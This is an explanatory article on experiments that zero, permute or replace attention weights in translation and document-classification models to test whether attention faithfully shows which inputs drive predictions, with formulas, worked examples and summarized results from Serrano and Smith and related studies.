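# Removing the largest attention weights in translation and classification models to test whether attention is faithful

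## How attention weights are removed and what is measured

Attention is a component of neural networks that combines many vectors into one by taking their weighted average. Networks for translation, text classification and text generation use it to combine information from all the words of an input. The weights are easy to display because each word has a single weight, which is never negative, and the weights sum to 1. Researchers and engineers often colour the words of a sentence by weight and assume that the words with the largest weights most influenced the model's output.

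Since 2019, a series of experiments has tested whether attention weights show which words a model's output depends on. The experimenter takes a trained model, sets its largest attention weight to zero or replaces all the weights with others, and records how the output changes. If the output depended on the most heavily weighted word, removing that weight should change the output. It sometimes does, but often the effect is surprisingly small, especially in text classifiers. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret this. A fair part of the disagreement is about procedure, such as what happens to the other weights after a removal and how large a shift in the output counts as a change.

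### Scores, weights and the context vector

*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention to machine translation. In the neural translation systems of the time, an encoder compressed the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector word by word. These systems translated long sentences poorly. The new design keeps a separate vector for every source word. Its encoder is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and carries a hidden state along. The encoder reads the sentence in both directions, so the vector hᵢ for word i also contains information about the words around it.

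Before each output word, the model computes a score eᵢ for every source position from the decoder's current state and hᵢ. The softmax function then converts the scores into attention weights:

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

The exponential makes every weight positive and the division makes them sum to 1. Scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, for example, have exponentials of about 6, 3 and 1, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The context vector is the weighted sum of the representations,

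c = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ

and the rest of the model receives c, without the separate hᵢ. Nobody marks the correct source word for each output word in the training data. The scoring function learns together with the rest of the network, and the weights are a by-product of learning to translate.

A translation model computes a new attention distribution for every output word. Translating a 15-word sentence into 20 words therefore produces 20 distributions of 15 weights each. A classifier that sorts reviews into positive and negative needs only one distribution per text. It computes one score per position and one context vector, which an output layer turns into a probability for each class. It has no decoder state to compare the words with. The classifiers that Serrano and Smith (2019) tested in *Is Attention Interpretable?* instead compute each score by comparing a transformed hᵢ with a vector that the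 model learned in training and that stays the same for every text.

In a simple classifier, everything the model has read reaches the output layer through the context vector c. The output layer of a recurrent translation model also receives the decoder's hidden state, which carries information about the words already produced and the earlier context vectors. A translation model may therefore get some words right even when removing weights has badly damaged c, because the sentence so far makes those words likely.

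### The claim, and what "faithful" means

Researchers have read attention weights as explanations since attention was first used in translation. Bahdanau and colleagues plotted the weights for a translation of "European Economic Area" into "zone économique européenne", and the plot showed "zone" aligned with "Area" across the two intervening words. They took such plots to show "which positions in the source sentence were considered more important". In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) stated and tested the assumption that inputs with high attention weights are responsible for the output. Serrano and Smith worked with a ranking, in which position i should have mattered more than position j if it has more weight.

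Both versions concern the representations hᵢ and only indirectly the words. Zeroing the weight of position i removes hᵢ from the average but leaves any information about word i that the encoder has spread into neighbouring representations. The method is based on the broader erasure experiments in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016), which also deleted whole words from the input and so removed that information too. Serrano and Smith chose the attention layer as the lowest standard that attention might meet, since the weights need only rank the inputs to their own layer.

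An explanation that passes such a test is called "faithful". The standard discussion of the term is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which distinguishes faithful explanations, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output, from plausible ones, which convince people. An explanation can have one property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm this can do with a judge who consults a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. If the program's explanation is convincing but wrong about how the program made its prediction, the judge will rely on reasoning the program never used.

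They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system computes its answers. Improved user performance is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Neither is the approval of human judges, who would not need the explanation if they already knew how the model worked. The most natural way to check attention weights, looking at whether they make sense, is therefore ruled out, and the evidence has to come from interventions.

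Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Another is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, and they place Jain and Wallace's permutation experiments under this assumption. The removal experiments rest on the third, the "linearity" assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent of one another. Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without endorsing it, and the arithmetic below shows how easily independence fails.

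Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against yes-or-no verdicts on faithfulness. Any explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means that for some inputs it will diverge from what the model does. Counterexamples can therefore be found for any method of explanation. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may differ between models, between tasks, and between regions of the input space within one task. This seems right, and it means the experiments should report what share of texts keep their prediction when the weights are scrambled, and how much the predictions change for the rest, since a single unchanged prediction proves little. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the formal criteria to later work, so they don't set a threshold for how often attention may mislead and still be faithful enough to use.

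### Removing a single weight

The basic intervention sets the largest attention weight to zero and divides the others by their sum, so that they again add up to 1. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, zeroing the first leaves 0.3 and 0.1, and dividing by 0.4 gives 0.75 and 0.25. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, get the same result by setting the score of the most attended source word to minus infinity before the softmax. If the exponentials of the scores in this example were 6, 3 and 1, the first would become 0 and the softmax would divide the other two by 4, again giving 0.75 and 0.25.

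In translation, changing the context vector for one output word would normally alter the decoder state for the next, so the experimenter must also decide whether to let the change carry over. Moradi and colleagues change each step in isolation, so a change at one word does not affect later ones.

The effect of the removal on the context vector has an exact formula. Once hᵢ is gone, the new context vector is

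c′ = (c − αᵢhᵢ) / (1 − αᵢ)

and subtracting c from both sides gives

c′ − c = (αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ)) · (c − hᵢ)

The first factor grows quickly with the weight, from 0.11 for a weight of 0.1 to 1 for a weight of 0.5 and 9 for a weight of 0.9. The second is the gap between the context vector and the removed representation. If hᵢ equals the context vector, removing it changes nothing, whatever its weight. The shift also equals αᵢ(c′ − hᵢ), where c′ is the average of all the other positions. Weights alone would therefore rank positions correctly only if every hᵢ were equally far from the average of the rest, which nothing in a model's training enforces.

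Engineers have derived the same formula while looking for ways to save memory in large language models. These models store two vectors for each earlier token (a word or piece of a word): a key, from which the model computes the score, and a value, which plays the part of hᵢ. Goel, Park and colleagues (2025) prove in *CAOTE* that deleting some of these pairs is exactly the same as zeroing their attention weights and rescaling the rest. *PeekKV* (2026) states the only condition, that αᵢ must be less than 1, because a position that holds all the weight leaves nothing to rescale. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* that a token is important only if it receives a non-negligible weight and its value differs meaningfully from the current output.

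A small effect could therefore mean that the model did not use the position, or that it used information that other positions also hold. The second explanation is plausible for recurrent encoders, because they copy information between neighbouring words. A large change in c can also leave the output unchanged if the later layers do not respond to changes in that direction.

Some experimenters zero a weight and leave the others unchanged. The context vector is then c − αᵢhᵢ, which equals (1 − αᵢ)c′, where c′ is the context vector after rescaling. It points in the same direction as c′ but is shorter. Removing a weight of 0.6, for example, leaves it with 40% of the length of c′. Serrano and Smith rescale to avoid this, because the later layers were not trained on such shortened vectors, and their response to one may be little guide to how they normally operate. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026),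 in *Contribution Weights*, set value vectors to zero, which has the same effect as zeroing weights without rescaling. In one of their tests, Moradi and colleagues zero every weight, so the context vector becomes zero and the decoder can use only its own state.

Any damage to a network can change its output, so the random-weight control applies the same removal at a randomly chosen position for comparison. If zeroing the largest weight changes the output no more than zeroing a random one, the largest weight does not mark a position that matters more to the output.

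### Replacing all the weights

Uniform weights give each of T positions the weight 1/T. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of imposing them. The first way is to keep the weights uniform during both training and testing, so the rest of the network can adapt. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, use this version to find out whether a task needs attention. They argue that if a model with frozen uniform weights does as well as one with learned weights, there is no point in asking whether the learned weights explain anything. The second way is to train the model normally and make the weights uniform only at test time. This shows how far a trained model depends on its learned weights, though part of any drop in performance will come from context vectors unlike those the model saw in training.

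For random weights, Vashishth and colleagues draw a number between 0 and 1 for each position and divide it by the total. On long texts, this gives no position a large weight. With 200 words, the total is about 100, so the largest random weight is only about 0.01, compared with 0.005 under uniform weights. Using random weights therefore mostly tests whether it matters that uniform weights are exactly equal.

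Permuting the weights is a harsher change. The experimenter shuffles the learned weights among the positions, so a weight of 0.6 keeps its value but may move to another word. Jain and Wallace use permutation to test whether the prediction would have changed if the model had attended to other words. In a sentence of T words, a random shuffle leaves the largest weight in place with probability 1/T, so Moradi and colleagues accept only shuffles that move it.

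Wiegreffe and Pinter object to tests that treat attention weights as independent of the rest of the model. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned alongside all the others, so a set of weights made up separately for each text may be one that no single trained model would produce. This objection applies most strongly to permuted and random weights. It applies less to removal with rescaling, because the remaining weights are exactly those that the softmax assigns to the remaining scores, although the resulting context vector may still be unusual.

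### Measuring the change

Let p be the output distribution before the intervention and q the distribution after it, with one probability for each class or vocabulary word k. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that moved between outcomes. For two classes, it is the size of the change in either one's probability.

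The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/mₖ)

With natural logarithms, Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 to ln 2, about 0.69. For small changes it grows roughly with the square of the shift in probability, so a value that looks negligible on a plot may reflect a shift that is not negligible. Papers differ in what they use it to measure. Jain and Wallace, and later Wiegreffe and Pinter, use it to compare two attention distributions and measure changes in the output with total variation distance. Serrano and Smith apply Jensen-Shannon divergence to the output. They calculate the divergence caused by removing the largest weight and subtract the divergence caused by removing a random weight. A positive difference means that removing the largest weight had the greater effect.

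A decision flip occurs when the most probable class or word changes, that is, when argmaxₖ pₖ ≠ argmaxₖ qₖ. This measure is the closest to what users notice, but it is crude, because a model nearly undecided between two classes flips after a slight change in its probabilities, while a very confident one can lose much of its confidence without flipping. Moradi and colleagues report the complement, the percentage of output words that stay the same.

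Other experiments report the loss of accuracy, or of BLEU, a score for the overlap between a translation and human reference translations. These figures are useful for judging whether a task needs attention, but they are weaker evidence about faithfulness. A model could change many of its decisions without losing accuracy, because changes from wrong to right answers cancel changes from right to wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels in tests of faithfulness for a related reason: an explanation should account for a model's mistakes just as well as for its successes.

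### A worked example

Take a classifier with two classes, A and B, and an input of three positions with attention weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose the output layer is linear and has no constant term. Each position then has a margin of its own, the amount by which its representation, taken alone, would favour A over B. Let the margins be 1.0, 0.8 and −2.0. The margin of the whole input is their weighted average,

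0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−2.0) = 0.64

and the probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.64)) = 0.655. The model chooses A.

Zeroing the largest weight changes the margin by (0.6/0.4) × (0.64 − 1.0) = −0.54, from 0.64 to 0.10. The probability of A falls to 0.525, so the model still predicts A. The table gives the other interventions.

| Intervention | Weights | Margin | Probability of A | TVD | JSD | Flip |
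|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.655 | – | – | – |
| Zero position 1 (largest weight) | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.130 | 0.0087 | no |
| Zero position 2 | 0.857, 0, 0.143 | 0.57 | 0.639 | 0.016 | 0.0001 | no |
| Zero position 3 | 0.667, 0.333, 0 | 0.93 | 0.718 | 0.063 | 0.0023 | no |
| Uniform weights | 0.333 each | −0.07 | 0.483 | 0.171 | 0.0151 | yes |
| Permuted weights | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | −0.86 | 0.297 | 0.357 | 0.0655 | yes |

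The position with the largest weight is also the one whose removal matters most, and it would pass the random-weight control against either of the others. The weights rank the other two positions in the wrong order. Position 2 has three times the weight of position 3, yet removing position 3 moves the margin more than four times as far (0.29 against 0.07), because position 3's margin of −2.0 is so far from the average. Removing position 3 also moves the margin in the opposite direction, making the model more confident of A, because position 3 is evidence for B. Attention weights have no sign, so a heat map of these three would show position 3 as a weak contributor to the decision for A, even though it is evidence against it.

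Without rescaling, zeroing the largest weight would give a margin of 0.04 and a probability of 0.510. The margin has the same sign as with rescaling. This is always true in a two-class model with a linear output layer and no constant term, because omitting the rescaling shortens the context vector but doesn't change its direction. If the model has a constant term or a further non-linear layer, the signs can differ, so the prediction can flip under one procedure but not the other.

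Both flips in the table come from position 3 gaining weight, from 0.1 to 0.33 in one case and to 0.6 in the other, not from the loss of position 1. The outcome also depends on the shuffle, since three of the five ways to rearrange these weights flip the decision and two leave it at A. This is why Vashishth and colleagues shuffle 100 times for each text and report the median change. The original margin matters too. A model that gave A a probability of 0.99 would have a margin of about 4.6, and all the shifts in the table would be far too small to flip its decision.

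Zeroing positions 1 and 2 together gives a result that the single removals do not foreshadow. Only position 3 is left, the margin drops to −2.0, and the probability of A falls to 0.119. Taken one at a time the two removals shift the margin by −0.54 and −0.07, which add up to −0.61; the joint shift is −2.64. Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, give the general formula for a set of positions with total weight P:

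c′ − c = Σ αᵢ(c − hᵢ) / (1 − P)

where the sum runs over the removed positions. Here P is 0.9, so the division by 1 − P multiplies everything by ten. Positions 1 and 2 hold similar evidence, and when only one of them goes, the rescaling hands most of its weight to the other. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the same trap for whole components of a network: if two of them do the same job, removing either one makes it look unimportant, and only removing both reveals what they do.

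## Document classifiers: removing the largest weight, then the next

In the worked example, removing either of the two largest weights left the decision unchanged, but removing both changed it. Serrano and Smith found a similar pattern in trained document classifiers. In 24 models, they zeroed the largest attention weight and compared the effect with that of zeroing a random weight. They then kept removing weights one at a time until the decision changed. The largest weight usually mattered more than a random one. But in the models they report most fully, removing it left the decision unchanged for 86 to 91% of documents, and the attention weights were often a poor guide to which weight to remove next.

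### The data and the models

Three of the four datasets contain reviews, and the model predicts the reviewer's rating. IMDB has ten possible ratings, while Amazon and Yelp have five each. In the fourth dataset, Yahoo Answers, the model sorts questions into ten topics. Amazon reviews are the shortest, averaging 73 words and about four sentences, and IMDB reviews are the longest, averaging 395 words and 16 sentences. The test sets range from 13,548 documents for IMDB to 650,000 for Amazon.

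Half the models are hierarchical, following a design that Yang and colleagues published in 2016. A first attention layer averages the words of each sentence into a sentence vector, and a second averages the sentence vectors into a document vector. This last attention layer typically has ten or fewer weights, one for each sentence. The other half are flat, with a single attention layer over all the words, which often has hundreds of weights. In both, a linear output layer followed by a softmax turns the document vector into class probabilities.

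Each design comes in three variants. The first has a recurrent encoder, which can carry information from anywhere in the sequence into any vector. The second has a convolutional encoder, which computes each vector from a word and its two neighbours on either side. The third has no encoder, so the attention layer of a flat model averages word vectors that contain no information about their context. Two designs, three variants and four datasets make 24 models.

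Serrano and Smith intervene only at the last attention layer. In a hierarchical model, this means removing whole sentences from the document average while leaving the word weights inside each sentence unchanged. This separates the attention layer from the encoder below it, but it has a drawback, which Serrano (2024) explains in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, a doctoral dissertation that revisits the study. Researchers often check an explanation method on inputs where they know which words the model must have used. They can't know which of the vectors reaching an attention layer the model must have used, because the encoder may have moved a word's information into any of them. The tests can only compare the largest weight with a random one, or one order of removal with another.

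The models classify between 45 and 76% of the test documents correctly. The experiment is still valid at low accuracy, but decisions probably flip more easily, because a model choosing between eight and nine stars will often give the two ratings similar probabilities.

### One weight at a time

Serrano and Smith first measure how much more the model's output changes, in Jensen-Shannon divergence, when they remove the largest attention weight than when they remove a random one. They plot this difference against the gap between the two weights. If larger weights mark more important positions, the difference should be positive, and it is for the vast majority of documents. Nearly all the negative values are close to zero, and most come from documents where the two weights were almost equal. Attention hardly distinguishes the two positions in those documents, so ranking them in the wrong order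 is a small error.

The sizes of the differences are weaker evidence that attention is faithful. Even when the largest weight exceeds the randomly chosen one by 0.4, many of the differences between the effects of removing each are close to zero. The differences become clearly larger only at wider gaps, where one position holds nearly all the attention.

The factor α/(1 − α) in the formula for the shift of the context vector helps explain this shape. Weights of 0.5 and 0.1 give factors of 1 and 0.11, so if the two representations were equally far from the context vector, removing the first would move that vector nine times as far as removing the second. A near-zero difference between their effects on the output therefore suggests that the heavily weighted sentence resembled the rest of the document, or that the output layer barely responded to the change. As a weight approaches 1, the factor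 grows so fast that removing even a representation close to the context vector has a visible effect.

The second test, which counts decision flips, is a useful check because probabilities can shift noticeably even when the divergence is small. The table gives the results for the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, as percentages of test documents.

| Dataset | Only the largest weight's removal flips | Only the random removal flips | Both flip | Neither flips | Decision unchanged without the largest weight |
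|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 | 90.9 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |

The informative documents are those where the decision flips after removing either the largest weight or a random other weight, but not both. In these documents, removing the largest weight flips the decision about nine times as often as removing the random one on IMDB and seven times as often on Yahoo Answers, but less than three times as often on Amazon. Document length may account for part of the weak Amazon result. In a four-sentence review, a random choice among the three sentences other than the heaviest picks the second heaviest one time in three, and that sentence may well hold a good share of the attention.

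In flat models with recurrent encoders, the evidence that the largest weight matters more than a random one looks much stronger. Removing the word with the largest weight flips 8 to 15% of decisions, while removing a random word flips 0.2 to 1.1%. Serrano and Smith find this unsurprising, because most words in a long document have tiny weights. A weight of 0.3 has a factor of 0.43 in the formula and a weight of 0.005 has a factor of 0.005, so the random word would have to lie about 85 times further from the context vector to have the same effect. Almost any set of weights with a clear peak would therefore pass this control, whether or not the peak was in a sensible place. The control is more demanding in the hierarchical models, where the weights are of comparable size, and the difference in decision flips is smaller there.

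### Several sentences that each suffice

Serrano and Smith call the single-weight results "tentatively positive" for attention, but they also call it startling that the decision so rarely changes. They attribute this to redundancy. A question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that would each be enough to classify it.

Rescaling strengthens this effect. Suppose a question has three sentences about sport with weights of 0.3 each, 90% of the attention in total, and two uninformative sentences with 0.05 each. When the experimenter removes one sport sentence, the weights of the other two rise to 0.43 each, so sport still holds 86%. The context vector hardly changes, although the model relied on the removed sentence as much as on any other. Removing one weight therefore tests whether that position was necessary, but gives little evidence about whether it contributed.

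A rival explanation is that removing some other single sentence would have flipped the decision, and attention failed to pick it out. Serrano and Smith's appendix provides evidence on this by repeating the test with the top item from two other rankings. One ranks positions by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each attention weight, and the other by that gradient multiplied by the weight. The table shows the percentage of documents whose decision flips when the top item is removed, in the order attention / gradient / gradient times attention. Each figure is the sum of the two relevant cells in Serrano and Smith's tables.

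| Model and encoder | Yahoo Answers | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, recurrent | 9.2 / 9.5 / 10.8 | 14.4 / 16.5 / 18.4 | 10.3 / 15.1 / 15.0 | 10.4 / 13.0 / 14.0 |
| Hierarchical, convolutional | 4.5 / 5.8 / 7.9 | 18.1 / 22.8 / 25.5 | 17.5 / 25.8 / 27.0 | 14.4 / 19.4 / 22.3 |
| Hierarchical, no encoder | 20.7 / 21.0 / 28.7 | 41.4 / 37.9 / 52.1 | 39.6 / 50.1 / 52.3 | 26.4 / 38.0 / 39.7 |
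| Flat, recurrent | 9.3 / 7.7 / 13.8 | 14.6 / 11.0 / 18.5 | 7.9 / 8.0 / 11.4 | 8.3 / 7.8 / 11.0 |
| Flat, convolutional | 7.2 / 13.6 / 20.4 | 17.5 / 17.0 / 27.2 | 8.1 / 17.4 / 35.4 | 12.9 / 12.5 / 21.7 |
| Flat, no encoder | 6.5 / 4.8 / 21.2 | 27.9 / 11.4 / 36.8 | 27.3 / 19.9 / 39.7 | 15.5 / 7.4 / 28.6 |

For the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, redundancy looks like the better explanation. Gradient times attention improves on attention by at most five percentage points, and removing the sentence it ranks highest still leaves 82 to 89% of decisions unchanged. For most of these documents, the decision probably doesn't depend on any single sentence.

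Elsewhere, the largest weight is clearly on the wrong word in many cases. In the flat convolutional model for Amazon reviews, removing the word with the largest weight flips 8.1% of decisions, while removing the word with the largest product of gradient and attention flips 35.4%. So in at least 27% of these reviews, removing the word with the most attention would not have changed the predicted rating, although removing a different single word would have.

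Serrano and Smith did not test every position in turn, which would have shown exactly how many decisions depend on a single one. *Reading Why* (2026), which proposes a new form of attention, makes this kind of comparison by deleting words from the input. In one of its models, deleting the word with the largest attention weight flips 31% of decisions, which is 58% of those that can be flipped by deleting a single word. Choosing the word by attention times gradient raises that 58% to 71%. Choosing it by input vector times gradient, which ignores attention, gives 81% in that model but only 26% in another.

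### Removing weights until the decision changes

If several sentences share the evidence for a class, the test has to remove several of them. Serrano and Smith remove representations one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, and rescale the remaining weights after each removal until the most probable class changes. A good ranking should put the representations that support the decision first, so the class should change after few removals.

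Ideally, Serrano and Smith would compare the number of weights removed before the decision flips with the size of the smallest set whose removal flips it. Finding that set means searching every subset of a document's positions, and there are more than a thousand subsets for ten sentences and over 10³⁰ for a hundred words, so they compare attention with other rankings instead. If another ranking keeps finding smaller sets, the attention ranking cannot be a good one. Matching the other rankings would not have shown that attention was right, though, and Serrano and Smith say explicitly that they don't treat the gradient rankings as a gold standard either.

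The rivals are a random order, the gradient order, and the order by gradient times attention. The gradient here is the rate at which the probability of the chosen class rises as the weight of position i rises, with the other weights held fixed. Its formula shows what it adds. Because the context vector is Σ αᵢhᵢ, a small increase in αᵢ adds a little of hᵢ to it. Write wₖ·hᵢ for the score that the output layer's weights for class k assign to hᵢ alone, pₖ for the probability of class k, and t for the chosen class. For a linear output layer with a softmax,

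∂pₜ/∂αᵢ = pₜ (wₜ·hᵢ − Σₖ pₖ wₖ·hᵢ)

The bracket compares how strongly hᵢ favours the chosen class with how strongly it favours the classes on average. With two classes, the expression reduces to p(1 − p) times the position's own margin, which the worked example assigned to each position. The gradient measures which way and how strongly hᵢ pushes the decision. The attention weight is only how much of hᵢ enters the average, and doesn't include the margin's size or sign.

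An example with three positions shows the difference. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the margins in favour of class A are 0.2, 2.0 and −1.5. The overall margin is 0.4, so the model chooses A. An experimenter who follows the attention weights removes position 1 first, which raises the margin to 0.6 and makes the model more confident. Removing position 2 as well leaves only the evidence against A, so the decision flips on the second removal. An experimenter who follows the gradient removes position 2 first, which lowers the margin to −0.29 and flips the decision on the first removal.

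Attention weights and gradients give complementary information. In the two-class case, removing position i changes the overall margin M by αᵢ/(1 − αᵢ) × (M − mᵢ), where mᵢ is the position's own margin. The attention weight determines the first factor, and the gradient ranks positions by the second. This explains why, with one item removed, the gradient does better than attention in 11 of the 12 hierarchical models, where the weights are all of a reasonable size. Attention does better in 9 of the 12 flat models, where the word with the strongest evidence may have a weight so small that removing it does nothing. (Serrano and Smith's appendix puts the gradient behind attention in 14 of the 24 models, but the cells in their tables add up to 10.) Gradient times attention combines the two and flips more decisions than attention alone in all 24 models.

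When weights were removed one after another until the decision flipped, following the gradient more often took fewer removals than following the attention weights. In all 16 models with encoders, the documents on which the gradient needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1, and in 10 of these models they made up more than half of the test documents. Attention often did better than a random order, so the weights carry some information, but in many cases it needed far more removals than either the gradient or the gradient times attention. Gradient times attention usually needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient alone.

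Counting removed items could exaggerate the gap between the attention and gradient rankings. If the rankings agree on the heavy items and differ only among the hundreds of words with negligible weights, a wrong order among those words could add many removals to attention's count, even though nobody looking at a heat map would read such tiny differences as a claim about importance. Serrano's dissertation addresses this objection by measuring how much of the original attention had been removed under each ranking when the decision flipped. For most models, the typical share was lower by about 0.25 or more under the gradient rankings than under the attention ranking. Removal in gradient order must therefore often skip positions with substantial weight, take out others with much less, and still flip the decision sooner. I think this answers the objection, at least as far as the main result is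 concerned.

A harder problem is that the test favours rankings that separate evidence for the chosen class from evidence against it. The gradient ranking removes the evidence for the class first and the evidence against it last, which is an efficient way to overturn a decision. Attention weights have no sign, so the attention ranking mixes the two kinds of evidence. In the three-position example, position 3 has a real influence on the output, but a ranking that placed it first would do badly. Serrano and Smith acknowledge that importance could instead mean influence towards any class, and on that definition the attention ranking would lose less. Part of the gradient ranking's lead therefore comes from information about sign that attention weights don't contain. Still, people who display a heat map next to a prediction usually offer it as a reason for that prediction, so the test does evaluate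 attention for the way people use it.

### How late the flips come

Even the better rankings often needed many removals to change the decision. In several of the models with encoders, the typical document lost all or nearly all its representations first. This is less surprising for a hierarchical model attending over six sentences than for a flat one attending over hundreds of words. A softmax usually produces a few large weights and many very small ones, so a reader of the heat map would expect the decision to change once the large weights were removed. In many documents, it changed only after many of the small ones had been removed too.

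When a single representation remains and the decision still stands, Serrano and Smith remove that one too and give the output layer a vector of zeros, which produces the same class for every document. A fraction of 1 therefore means that the last representation alone was enough to sustain the decision, which flipped only when the model had no input left. If the model had originally chosen the zero vector's class, even this step may not flip the decision. Serrano and Smith exclude documents whose decisions never flipped, which makes flips look somewhat earlier than they would across the whole test set. They also exclude documents with only one sentence or word at the final layer, because these have only one possible removal order.

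Late flips are a problem for attention as an explanation even when its order is correct. If a decision depends on hundreds of words together, a list of them explains little because nobody can take it in. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, later used the same three rankings on five other datasets, including a set of hospital records that average 2,180 words. With gradient times attention, the best of the rankings, they had to delete about 220 words from the average record before the predicted diagnosis changed.

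### Encoders that spread the evidence

Serrano and Smith suspected that the recurrent encoder explained why one leftover vector, with one of the smallest weights in the document, could be enough to classify it. Researchers working on translation had already observed that such encoders can shift a word's information to a neighbouring position. In a classifier, the encoder might copy information from a few telling words into the vectors of many others. Removing the telling words' own vectors would then have little effect.

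The comparison of encoders supports this. Flat models with a convolutional encoder, which can spread a word's information by only two places, change their decision after losing a much smaller fraction of their attention weights than those with a recurrent encoder. With no encoder, the fraction is much smaller still. Hierarchical models differ less between the recurrent and convolutional encoders, which makes sense because a window of a few neighbouring sentences already covers much of a short document.

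Attention also does better in models without encoders, where each word's vector is unaffected by the words around it. In these models, Serrano and Smith found the attention order about as good as the gradient order, or better, though gradient times attention was often better still. In the flat version, this may be because each attention score depends only on the vector at its position, which without an encoder is the same wherever the word occurs. If "superb" outweighs "film" in one review, it does so in all of them. The attention layer is in effect a fixed list of words and their importance, and training can raise the scores of the words that usually decide the rating.

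Mixing may not be the full explanation, however, because decisions without an encoder are also more fragile. These models are 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points less accurate than those with recurrent encoders, and Serrano and Smith note that their decisions also mostly flip sooner when weights are removed in random order. In the hierarchical models, dropping the recurrent encoder makes removing the largest weight two to four times as likely to flip the decision (from 10.3 to 39.6% on Amazon, for example). It increases the flips from removing a random weight by about the same factor (from 5.4 to 19.8%). Removing any sentence's weight is therefore more likely to flip the decision, but the largest weight stands out from the others no more than before.

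*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the recurrent encoder and changing only how similar its vectors are. It first measures their similarity by conicity, the average cosine of the angle between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states. Conicity is 1 if every vector points the same way. Across the paper's datasets, the hidden states of a standard recurrent encoder had conicities between 0.43 and 0.77, which correspond to angles of roughly 65 to 40 degrees from the mean. Vectors with random directions in the same space had far lower conicity. For two sets of medical records it was 0.02, which corresponds to almost a right angle.

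When all the hᵢ lie in a narrow cone, so does every weighted average of them, and very different attention weights produce similar context vectors. In the removal formula, the gap between the context vector and the removed representation tends to be small for every position, so removing even a large weight changes the context vector little. Angles of 40 to 65 degrees still leave room for differences, which fits with the largest weight mattering more than a random one.

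Mohankumar and colleagues then trained the encoder with a penalty on conicity. On Yelp reviews, conicity fell from 0.53 to 0.06, while accuracy barely changed, from 95.6% to 95.4%. On IMDB, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy dropped by about one point. When they repeated the removal test on these models, removing a much smaller fraction of the weights, largest first, was enough to flip decisions. The models classify about as well as the originals, so the change is harder to attribute to a generally weaker model. I take this as the best evidence that removal tests on recurrent classifiers show so little in large part because the vectors are similar.

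In the same study's standard models, punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the tokens in Yelp reviews but received 28.6% of the attention. On Amazon, they made up 10.5% and received 34.0%. A full stop has no meaning specific to a restaurant, but its hidden state may hold a summary of the sentence it ends, which the model could reasonably use. A heat map would still colour the full stop. Serrano and Smith similarly conclude from their own results that a weight on a contextualised vector "does not necessarily map neatly back to the original tokens", or at least that users should not assume it does.

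Deleting the words themselves also removes the copies. Chrysostomou and Aletras ran their tests this way, and the results below are for models that use ordinary attention. The figures are averages over datasets and over two ways of computing attention scores. The perceptron processes each word separately, so its vectors contain no context.

| Encoder | Flips from deleting the word with the largest weight | Fraction deleted before a flip, by attention | By gradient | By gradient times attention |
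|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Recurrent (GRU) | 6.2% | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Convolutional | 9.3% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Perceptron | 8.0% | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The encoders follow the same broad pattern as in Serrano and Smith's study, with decisions flipping later where there is more mixing. Copies of a word's information in neighbouring vectors can't be the only obstacle, because deleting the word should have removed them and brought the encoders closer together. Mixing also interferes in a second way. A heavily weighted position may hold information from a different word, in which case deleting the word at that position removes the wrong one. Ranking by gradients with respect to attention weights has the same weakness, which may be why those rankings also do worst with recurrent encoders.

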